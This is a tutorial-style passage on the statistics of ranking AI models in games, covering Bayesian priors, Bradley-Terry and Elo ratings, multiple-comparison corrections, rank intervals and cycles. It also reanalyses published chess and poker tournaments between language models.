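A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that Sol is the better player, which is what most people want to know. It starts with a prior, a description of which win probabilities seemed plausible before the match, and updates it with the results.

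For games without draws, the easiest prior is a beta distribution, which works like a set of imaginary games played beforehand. If the prior has a wins and b losses, a match with 118 wins and 82 losses updates it to a + 118 wins and b + 82 losses, with an average of (a + 118)/(a + b + 200). With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, all win probabilities are equally plausible before the match. With 50 of each, the true win probability is probably between 40% and 60%.

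| Prior (wins–losses) | Average after 118–82 | 95% range after 118–82 | Chance that Sol is better | Same chance after a 3–0 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 58.9% | 52% to 66% | 99.4% | 94% |
| 10–10 | 58.2% | 52% to 65% | 99.2% | 74% |
| 50–50 | 56.0% | 50% to 62% | 98.1% | 62% |

After three games, the choice of prior almost entirely determines the conclusion about which player is probably better. After 200 games it hardly affects that conclusion, though it still affects the estimated size of the gap. With the 1–1 prior, there is an 87% chance that Sol's win probability is above 55%, which is more useful than a p-value to someone deciding which model to use.

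The two models' almost equal overall ratings are only weak evidence that they are equally good at poker. Plomecka and colleagues found that the gap between two models averages 235 Elo points in a single game, compared with 92 points in overall ratings. A prior closer to 10–10 is therefore more reasonable than the 50–50 prior. If readers might disagree about the prior, the organiser can show the result for two or three priors, as in the table.

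The prior matters most when testing whether the players are exactly equal. The 31% chance of equality after 118–82 came from treating every other win probability as equally plausible. With the 50–50 prior on those probabilities instead, the chance falls to about 17%.

### Reporting that there is no clear gap

A high p-value can mean that the players are close or that the match was too short to tell. Two 40-game matches between Opus 5 and Sol show the difference between these two cases.

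In Dark Hex, Opus 5 won 25 games and lost 15. The p-value is 0.15, and the 95% interval for its win probability runs from 47% to 76%. The models could be equal, or Opus 5 could be far ahead, so this match provides no clear evidence of a gap and no evidence that the gap is small. (The arena's Dark Hex ratings put the models just 2 points apart, so the direct score may be partly luck.)

In the Coin Game, each model won seven games and they drew 26, so the score is even. Because of the draws, its standard error is only 4.7 points. This match is evidence that the gap is small, if small means a score between 40% and 60%.

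An equivalence test checks whether the gap between two players is too small to matter. The organiser chooses the largest gap that would not matter, which sets a range around 50%, and then runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the range. For the Coin Game, the 90% interval is 42% to 58%, so the result passes for a range of 40% to 60% but fails for 45% to 55%. For Dark Hex, the interval is about 49% to 74%, so the result fails for both ranges.

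The organiser must fix the range before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. Anyone who has already seen the results can choose a range just wide enough to pass.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses is a good example of what to report. Over ten board games, Sol outranked 75.6% of its opponents in one harness and 75.4% in the other. The gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.6 to +9.3. The interval shows that neither harness is better by 10 points or more, but a difference of 5 points in either direction is possible. Readers would learn neither fact from a report that the difference was not significant.

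Showing that a gap is small takes about as many games as detecting a small gap. If two players are exactly equal and never draw, an organiser needs about 860 games for an 80% chance of showing that each player's win probability is between 45% and 55%. For a range of 40% to 60%, about 214 games are enough.

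## Rank more than two players

A ranking of 39 models orders 741 pairs, and many of those pairs have met only a few times. Most arenas therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one strength rating, to all the results at once. This measures most gaps well, but neighbours in the ranking are often too close to order reliably, and a single rating per player can't describe cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

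### The Bradley–Terry model

If γᵢ is the strength of player i, a positive number, the model's win probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in 75% of games. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so strengths of 6 and 2 give the same win rate. An Elo rating puts strength on a logarithmic scale: a player with strength γ has a rating of 400 log₁₀ γ.

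Suppose A has won 30 of 40 games against C, B has won 24 of 40 against C, and A and B have won one game each against each other. A's odds against C are 3 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, so the results against C alone make A a 2-to-1 favourite over B, with a win probability of 67%, or a lead of 120 Elo points. The two direct games suggest an even match, but two games are little evidence, so including them lowers the estimate only to 65%, or 108 points.

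To find the strengths, a program starts with every player at 1 and repeatedly replaces each strength with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j N_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

where Wᵢ is the player's total number of wins (a draw counts as half) and Nᵢⱼ is the number of games between i and j. A has 31 wins in 42 games, so its first new value is 31/(42/2) = 1.48. B gets 25/21 = 1.19 and C gets 26/40 = 0.65. When the numbers stop changing, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 2.88 to 1.55 to 1. Each player's expected number of wins then equals its actual number.

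The gap between A and B has a standard error of about 80 points, so its 95% interval runs from −49 to +265. This is about as precise as an estimate from 21 direct games.

Game Arena's ratings depend on this kind of inference. It retired six models in early October 2026, including OpenAI's o3, before Gemini 4 Carbon arrived, so o3 and Gemini 4 Carbon have never played each other. Because they share many opponents, the ratings that Plomecka and colleagues published can still compare them, and put Gemini 4 Carbon 260 points ahead, a win probability of about 82%. If two groups of players had never met and had no opponents in common, no fit could compare them.

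### Why running Elo ratings depend on the order of games

The traditional Elo system updates ratings after every game rather than fitting all the results at once. It changes each player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), the same rule that Duersch and colleagues used to measure skill and chance. Chess organisations typically use a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

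Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose players A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each wins five games out of ten. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A finishes about 50 points behind B. If B wins the first five instead, A finishes about 50 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the totals, so it rates the players as equal in both cases.

The order matters because recent games count more than old ones. However long two equal players play, the gap between their ratings keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 75 points when K is 32 and about 53 points when K is 16. Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but the first game of a fixed language model version is as informative as its last.

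Early comparisons of language models used running Elo ratings. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two players and shuffled the results into different orders. The ratings were stable if one player won at least 60% of the games. When the win probability was close to 50%, the order of the games could determine which player was rated higher, especially with a large K. The same happened with human judgements of two versions of the Dolly model, which split 51 to 49.

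Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders removed most of the instability. A very small K was not a reliable substitute. In a three-player test with K set to 1, the weakest player finished second even after averaging, probably because the ratings moved too slowly. An organiser who has all the results can avoid both problems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

### Game Arena's unified leaderboard

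Plomecka and colleagues' unified leaderboard of November 2026 gives each model one rating across all ten games. It weights each result by 1 divided by the number of results in that kind of game, so all ten count equally. Otherwise poker would count more than three times as much as chess.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424.1, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.1. The 95% intervals, from a bootstrap with 500 resamples, are about 14 points wide on average, so Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first, but the 5-point gap between second and third is too small to settle their order.

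The 5-point gap between Argon and Fable 5.2 corresponds to a win probability of 50.7%. A model with that advantage would still lose a best-of-five match about 49% of the time. By the sample-size formula for a win rate, a direct match with 80% power would need

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84 \times 0.5}{0.0072}\right)^2 \approx 38{,}000$$

games. The whole tournament can't settle the order either. The intervals of the two models imply a standard error of about 5 points for the gap, as precise as a direct match of about 4,800 games. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −5 to +15. Detecting a true 5-point gap with 80% power would require a standard error of 1.8 points, or roughly eight times as many games. At Game Arena's average prices, that would bring the total cost to more than $11 million.

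The intervals cover only the luck in the games, but the ratings also depend on the organiser's choices. When Plomecka and colleagues combined the ten games in six other ways, between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. The top four models stayed in the top four under five of the six, and also when any one of the ten games was left out. The order in the middle of the table is less certain than the intervals suggest.

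Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 310.6 in the first release, with an interval from 302 to 319. After 16 models joined and eight others got a new harness, its rating was 283.6, with an interval from 277 to 290. GPT-5.5 and its harness had not changed, and both releases use the average of the 15 unchanged models as a fixed reference point. The first interval was a reasonable estimate for the first set of opponents, but not for the later one. Rankings changed much less than ratings. Only two of the 105 pairs among the unchanged models swapped places.

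### Overlapping intervals are not a test

People often compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. The gap is usually real if the intervals don't overlap, but it can also be real when they do.

Two ratings can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the ratings have independent errors and the same standard error s, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the ratings exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. With intervals 14 points wide, s is about 3.6, so gaps between about 10 and 14 points are significant despite the overlap.

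For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 221.8, with an interval from 215.9 to 228.4, and GPT-6.1 Terra is rated 210.6, with an interval from 203.2 to 217.5. The intervals overlap, but the gap of 11.2 points is about 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02).

It is better to compute an interval for the gap itself. An organiser can record the difference between the two ratings in every bootstrap resample and take the middle 95% of those differences. This also accounts for errors that the two ratings share, such as those that come from a common opponent. In a fitted model,

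$$\text{variance of the gap} = \text{var}(R_i) + \text{var}(R_j) - 2\,\text{cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two ratings tend to be too high or too low together.

This method separates 693 of the 741 pairs on the unified leaderboard, meaning that the interval for the gap between the two players excludes zero. Most of those pairs are far apart in the table. Among the 38 pairs of neighbours, it separates only 11.

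### Testing hundreds of pairs at once

If all 39 models were equally good, testing each of the 741 pairs at the 5% level would still produce about 37 false gaps on average (741 × 0.05). There are two common corrections.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of finding even one false gap to 5%. With 741 pairs, each test has to pass at 0.0067%, which requires a gap of about four standard errors instead of two. If the standard error is 5 points, that is a gap of at least 20 points. Based on the published ratings, about 630 of the 741 pairs would pass.

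The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false gaps among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its position divided by the number of tests. That test and all those before it pass. On the unified leaderboard, the threshold for the 693rd p-value is 693/741 × 5% = 4.7%, so this correction would change very little. The correction is stricter when fewer of the gaps are large.

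*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) shows how strict a correction for multiple comparisons can be. Li, Lin and colleagues tested nine language models on six simple video games with five levels each, and each model played every level five times. They compared the models pair by pair on each level, for 697 tests in total. None of the differences was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

This doesn't mean that the models were equally good. Even if one model wins all five runs of a level and the other loses all five, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Such a result would pass the correction only if at least 111 of the 697 pairs were that lopsided. With nine runs per level, a single pair that lopsided would pass even the Bonferroni correction.

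Dividing the data into so many small comparisons removed most of the statistical power. In the game Escape, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of its 25 runs across the five levels and Llama 3.1 405B won none, a difference that would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons.

The same problem affects Li and colleagues' test of whether showing models the game's recent history helps them. They found no significant effect in 55 comparisons and advise readers to treat the differences as noise. But Llama 3.2 90B won none of 25 runs of the game Aliens without the history and 13 of 25 with it. If the runs were independent, luck would produce a split like that about once in 34,000 tries. Runs on the same level are probably not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker, but the history probably helped this model in this game.

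### Intervals for ranks

A reader of a leaderboard often wants to know which ranks a model could plausibly have. The economist Magne Mogstad and his co-authors developed intervals for ranks to compare neighbourhoods and countries, and the idea carries over to AI models:

1. Test every gap with a correction for the number of pairs.
2. For each model, count how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse.
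3. The best plausible rank is one more than the number of better models. The worst is the total number of models minus the number of worse ones.

The table applies a simple version to the unified leaderboard. It uses the Bonferroni threshold of 20 points and assumes that every gap has a standard error of 5 points.

| Model | Rating | Rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 1 | 1 |
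| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 3 | 2–3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 5 | 5–7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 195.3 | 19 | 14–24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 39 | 35–39 |

The top of the table is fairly certain, while Grok 4.7 could rank anywhere from 14th to 24th. Its rating is as precise as those of the leaders, but its rank is uncertain because so many models have similar ratings.

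Bonferroni makes these intervals a little wider than necessary because it doesn't account for the fact that errors in gaps involving the same model tend to be correlated. The organiser can avoid this with a bootstrap, recording the largest error among all the gaps in each resample, measured in standard errors. The threshold is then the value that only 5% of resamples exceed.

### Rankings that depend on a few results

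Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of results whose removal would change which player ranks first. Their method estimates how much each result affects the gap between two players, drops the most influential results, and fits the Bradley–Terry model again without them. It can miss a fragile ranking, but the second fit confirms every reversal it reports.

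| Data | Results | Enough to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images), human votes | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions), human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Dropping them moved it past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. (One passage in the paper has the two models the other way round, but dropping a model's losses can only help it.)

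Unexpected losses affect a rating most. If a player has had 1,000 games against equal opponents, dropping a loss to one of them raises its rating by about 0.35 points, while dropping a loss in a game it had a 95% chance of winning raises it by about 0.66. Dropping two votes can change first place only if the leaders are almost level, and a bootstrap interval for the gap between them would normally show that too.

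Huang and colleagues chose which results to drop, so their test describes a worst case. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The test also measures something different from a significance test. In a direct match between players with a true win probability of 50.7%, the stronger one wins about 1.4% more of the games than it loses. Dropping that share of the games, all of them wins, levels the score whether they have played a thousand games or a million. More games can make a small lead statistically significant without making it larger.

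A more common check is to split the games into two random halves, rank the players on each half, and see how well the rankings agree. The full ranking is more stable than this comparison suggests, because it uses twice as many games as each half. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used this kind of check in a tournament of ten language models in 22 social games, such as Werewolves and Liar's Dice, and describes its ranking as stable with the 4,588 games played. Rankings for matrix games, bluffing games and economic games differed from the overall ranking by more than the disagreement between random halves could explain.

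The rankings for single games are less certain. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. Each model played each of these games only 54 times. If all 18 competitive games were pure luck, a given model would come first in at least three of them about 27% of the time. The games clearly aren't all pure luck, but some of Qwen3-1.7B's first places could be.

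### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C by an even larger margin. Real results can contradict this. In the 2006 computer poker competition, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot. These matches had margins instead of win rates, so the equivalent model gives each program one strength and predicts each margin from the difference. The best fit to the three results looks like this, in bb/100:

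| Match | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| BluffBot against Monash BPP | −10 | +53 |
| Monash BPP against Teddy | +54 | +117 |
| Teddy against BluffBot | −44 | +19 |

The model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and every prediction is off by 63 bb/100. Playing more hands wouldn't help, because no set of three strengths can describe a cycle in which each player beats one opponent and loses to the other.

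Combining several games can create a circle even if none of them has one. Suppose A is best at chess, followed by B and then C. In poker the order is B, C, A, and in bargaining it is C, A, B. A then beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The three would get equal unified ratings, which are fair as averages but predict individual matches poorly. In SOCIALGYM, even the two sides of one game could produce different rankings. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the Resistance side of a hidden-role game, with a rating of 1,296, but only average as a Spy, with 1,076.

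Luck produces many circles in the results, so counting them is not a good test. If three equal players each play the other two once, they form a circle a quarter of the time. Boubdir and colleagues show in simulations that close ratings can come out in the wrong order. They treat this as a failure of transitivity, the rule that A should beat C if A beats B and B beats C. But their simulated results contained no circles, so those errors came from the rating method.

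A better check is to compare each pair's direct score with the score the fitted model predicts. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 games to 40. The model gives all three players the same strength and predicts 50–50 for every pair. Each result is two standard errors from that prediction, which is only borderline evidence on its own, but the squares of the three deviations add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If one strength per player were enough to explain the results, luck would produce a total that large only about once in 1,900 tries.

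For larger groups, the organiser compares the total with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of pairs that played, minus the number of players, plus one. The check needs a reasonable number of direct games for each pair, but Game Arena's scheduler stops most lopsided pairs after a few games, which leaves little evidence that could reveal an upset.

### Ratings from game theory

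If the results contain strong circles, an organiser can use a rating based on game theory, such as Nash averaging. This method uses an imagined game in which two people each secretly choose a player, and the two players then compete. The Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of players that no other choice can beat on average. Each player's rating is its expected result against that mixture.

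In the 2006 poker competition, Hyperborean beat all three other programs, so the mixture contains only Hyperborean. BluffBot is rated −5 bb/100, Teddy −41 and Monash BPP −72. Monash BPP drops below Teddy because Nash averaging ignores the match between them. Nash averaging also prevents a developer from improving a program's rating by entering many opponents that it beats easily.

However, the rating depends on fewer results, so it can be very sensitive to luck. Hyperborean beat BluffBot by only 5 bb/100, which is less than two standard errors. If BluffBot had won by 5 instead, Hyperborean, BluffBot and Teddy would each have beaten one of the others and shared first place, even though Teddy had the worst average of the four programs.

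An average rating is usually better for predicting results against a typical field, and Nash averaging is better for choosing a player that will face the strongest opponents. Neither can predict every pairing, so an organiser who finds a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, should also publish the table of direct results with the number of games for each pair.

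## Check a ranking that someone else published

Published rankings of AI players often consist of a table of scores and the name of a winner. The scores and the number of games are usually enough for a rough standard error, so a reader can still judge how far to trust the order. These seven questions are worth asking, and the first two often settle the matter:

1. How many independent games did each pair play? In n games without draws, the smallest win probability that a match detects with 80% power is about 50% plus 1.4/√n. In heads-up poker with a standard deviation of 130 bb/100, the smallest detectable edge is about 364 bb/100 divided by the square root of the number of 100-hand blocks. Hands count for less if stacks carry over or the models keep notes.
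2. What did the organiser score, and did the players know? Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told every model in their poker tournament to maximise its expected winnings, because a model might otherwise protect its chips or play to entertain.
3. Did the players swap seats and, in card games, replay the same cards? If not, the scores are usually noisier, and one player may have moved first more often.
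4. Is there an interval, and is it plausible? *Playing the Player* (2025), a paper on an adaptive poker program, puts a margin of about ±2 bb/100 on results from 64,000 hands. As a 95% margin, that would need a standard deviation of about 26 bb/100, less than half the typical value for limit hold'em. At 100 bb/100, the margin would be about ±8.
5. Who decided when to stop, and who chose which games to publish? A schedule fixed in advance is the safest answer.
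6. How many comparisons were possible? Somebody always comes first, and the leader of nine equal players finishes about 1.5 standard errors above even on average.
7. How did the organiser count failures? An illegal move can cost the whole game, as in Game Arena's chess, or much less, as in its poker, where a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold.

### The August 2025 chess exhibition

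*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reports that the organisers used preliminary test matches to seed the eight models in this three-day knockout. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. The models often played all four games anyway. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 by 4–0 each.

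If the players were equal and no games were drawn, a given model would win all four games of a round one time in 16 and all twelve games over three rounds one time in 4,096. Any of the eight models could have done this, so the chance that one of them would is one in 512. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for o3's twelve wins. If o3 had the same chance of winning each game, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance is 74% to 100%.

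The four wins against Kimi K2 are weak evidence about chess skill. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that none of those games lasted more than eight moves, because in each one Kimi K2 failed four times in a row to find a legal move. Without those games, the interval widens to 63–100%. In the quarterfinals, only the match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus had more checkmates than forfeits, so that round mostly tested whether a model could keep track of the board.

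The final is better evidence about chess but has only four games. Two equal players would finish 4–0, one way or the other, in one match out of eight, and the interval for o3's win probability against Grok 4 runs from 40% to 100%. The moves also add some information. Binh (2025), in *ChatGPT defeats Grok 4 to win chess tournament for AI*, cites Chess.com's accuracy scores of 90.8% for o3 and 80.2% for Grok 4. But o3 also made serious mistakes. In a game from the final that The Spectator's *LLM chess* (2025) annotates, o3's eleventh move let Grok 4 attack o3's queen and the rook behind it at the same time.

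After the first of the three days, Pinhata thought that Grok 4 had played the best chess. By the end, according to BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, Pinhata was calling Grok's play "unrecognizable". Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that Grok 4 needed an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black, to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2 and reach the final. Second place in the bracket therefore depended on a single game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost it, never met o3.

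The all-play-all ranking is much more informative. Google had planned more than a hundred games per pair, but the organisers reported 40 or more in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later ran another all-play-all chess tournament with both models, once from the normal starting position and once from 20 popular openings. The table converts the rating gaps into win probabilities, ignoring draws.

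| Ranking | o3 | Grok 4 | Gap | o3's win probability | Chance that o3 wins 4–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,686 | 1,395 | 291 | 84% | 50% |
| Later, normal start | 1,009 | 773 | 236 | 80% | 40% |
| Later, 20 openings | 934 | 739 | 195 | 75% | 32% |

The August ratings are estimates on a human scale, and Chessdom gives no intervals for them, so the 84% is rough. In both later tournaments, the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap. So the bracket and the all-play-all rankings both indicate that o3 was stronger than Grok 4, but only the rankings show by how much.

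The bracket alone is enough for a reporter to write that, in this set-up, o3 was clearly stronger than the opponents it met, one of which could not keep making legal moves. With the rankings, the reporter could add that o3 would beat Grok 4 in roughly four games out of five.

### PokerBattle.ai

In October 2025, nine language models played a no-limit hold'em cash game on PokerBattle.ai, a site built by Max Pavlov, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes four nine-player tables running in parallel with blinds of $10 and $20. Each model had $100,000 in play money and bought in for $2,000, or 100 big blinds.

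*AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, quotes a result table that lists 3,799 hands for each of the top three players. Dividing a player's profit by $20 and then by 37.99 gives the win rate in bb/100. For o3, that is 36,691/20/37.99, or about 48.

If the standard deviation is 100 bb/100, the standard error of each win rate is 100/√37.99, or about 16. The standard deviation can also be estimated from a similar game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), where six language models played 500 hands at each of ten tables. The win rates of the three most profitable models had standard deviations of 42, 54 and 71 bb/100 between tables. Multiplying by √5 converts these to 100-hand blocks and gives 95, 120 and 159, with a root mean square of 127. That raises the standard error in PokerBattle.ai to about 21, which is still approximate because the estimate comes from only ten tables with six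 players each.

| Model | Profit | Win rate (bb/100) | 95% interval (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +$36,691 | +48 | +8 to +89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +$33,641 | +44 | +4 to +85 |
| Grok 4 | +$28,796 | +38 | −3 to +78 |
| Kimi K2 | −$13,970 | −18 | −59 to +22 |

TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits o3 with the most consistent game. But o3 finished 10 bb/100 ahead of Grok 4, which came third, and the standard error of that gap is about 29. Without any other information, the chance that o3 is better than Grok 4 is about 64%, and the chance that it is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 55%. Detecting a true gap of 10 bb/100 with 80% power would take about 234,000 hands per model, 62 times as many as each played.

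One large pot could have changed the order. Van der Hoeven describes a hand in which o3 held two aces and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two queens, put in 500 big blinds. Winning 500 big blinds adds 13 bb/100 to a model's result over 3,799 hands, more than the gap between first and third. TechRadar cites o3's wins in three of the five biggest pots as a sign of its steady play, but a lucky player's record would look the same.

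The results also depend heavily on Llama 4, which lost its entire $100,000, while the top three won $99,128 between them. Llama 4 entered more than 60% of hands and rarely folded, and the other models tried to play more pots against it. The ranking therefore partly shows who profited most from one very weak opponent, as in the 2006 bankroll tournament.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later ran a heads-up tournament with 180,000 hands per model, in which o3 won 30 bb/100, Grok 4 won 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 13. Second and third place were reversed from PokerBattle.ai. This shows how little the PokerBattle.ai order can be relied on, though it doesn't prove that order wrong, because the format was different.

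Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, considers 3,800 hands too few to conclude firmly who plays best but enough to identify patterns in how the models play. Both points are reasonable. The share of hands that a model enters has a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points after 3,799 hands, because each hand counts equally, as entered or not, whatever the size of the pot.

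The data show that Llama 4 was by far the weakest of the nine models at poker, but 3,799 hands are too few to rank the top three.

### A hobby tournament with 1,000-hand matches

In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) had six language models play heads-up no-limit hold'em. Each of the 15 pairs played one 1,000-hand match, and the tournament cost $234.33. A player who lost all its chips bought a new stack, which happened 368 times. The profits and win rates imply a big blind of 10 chips, and the returns on investment imply a stack of 1,000, or 100 big blinds.

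| Model | Win rate (bb/100) | Share of hands won | Rebuys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +143 | 54.3% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +90 | 49.9% | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +87 | 38.6% | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 | +40 | 61.2% | 46 |
| Mistral Large | −42 | 35.7% | 54 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −318 | 63.9% | 164 |

A ranking by hands won would put DeepSeek Chat first, although it lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

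Game Arena's poker results can be used to estimate the standard deviation of heads-up play between language models. GPT-5.2's 95% interval is ±7 bb/100 over 180,000 hands, which implies a standard deviation of 7/1.96 × √1,800, or about 150 bb/100. The same calculation for all ten models gives values from 87 to 260 bb/100, with a median of about 160.

If the standard deviation is 160 bb/100, a 1,000-hand match has a standard error of 160/√10, or about 51 bb/100. Such a match can reliably detect only an edge of about 142 bb/100 or more, which is nearly twice what a player loses by always folding. A model with a true edge of 20 bb/100, four times that of a strong professional, would lose such a match about 35% of the time.

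The overall win rates are more precise because each model played 5,000 hands, which gives a standard error of about 23 bb/100. GPT-5.2 is 54 bb/100 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 1.7 standard errors of the gap, which isn't significant even before correcting for 15 pairwise comparisons. DeepSeek Chat is clearly last, more than eight standard errors behind Mistral Large.

DeepSeek Chat also accounts for 88% of all the chips lost. If GPT-5.2 won 45% of those chips in its match against DeepSeek Chat, it would have only broken even against the other four models. Readers can't check this because Ohanian's head-to-head results give the share of hands won in each match, not the chips.

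The 368 rebuys, about one every 41 hands, show that the models often played for very large pots. If one player in every match had folded every hand, there would have been only about 105. If each player who rebought had lost its stack in a single hand, those hands alone would produce a standard deviation of about 157 bb/100. Some stacks shrank gradually, which lowers that figure, but the shorter stack also won some all-in hands, which raises it.

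The rebuys are much less useful for describing each model's style. Ohanian reads GPT-5.2's 12 rebuys as a sign of discipline, but a winning player rarely goes broke, because an opponent with 100 big blinds can't take a stack of 300 in one hand. DeepSeek Chat had to rebuy at least 154 times to lose as many chips as it did. The share of hands entered is a better guide, and by that measure every model played loosely. Even the tightest models entered 57% of hands, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek Chat entered more than 80%. Such loose play isn't unusual for language models, since the ten in Game Arena's heads-up tournament ranged from 55% to 96%.

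Ohanian leaves counting invalid actions and fallback moves to future work, so some of DeepSeek Chat's losses may come from badly formatted answers instead of bad decisions.

Ohanian acknowledges that the sample is too small and suggests 5,000 to 10,000 hands per pair. Even 10,000 hands would reliably detect only edges of about 45 bb/100 or more. Detecting 20 bb/100 takes about 50,000 hands per pair, which would cost roughly $11,700 for all 15 pairs at the same price per hand. Until then, the results show only that DeepSeek Chat lost heavily to the other five models in this set-up, and that GPT-5.2 won the most chips but may not be the best player.
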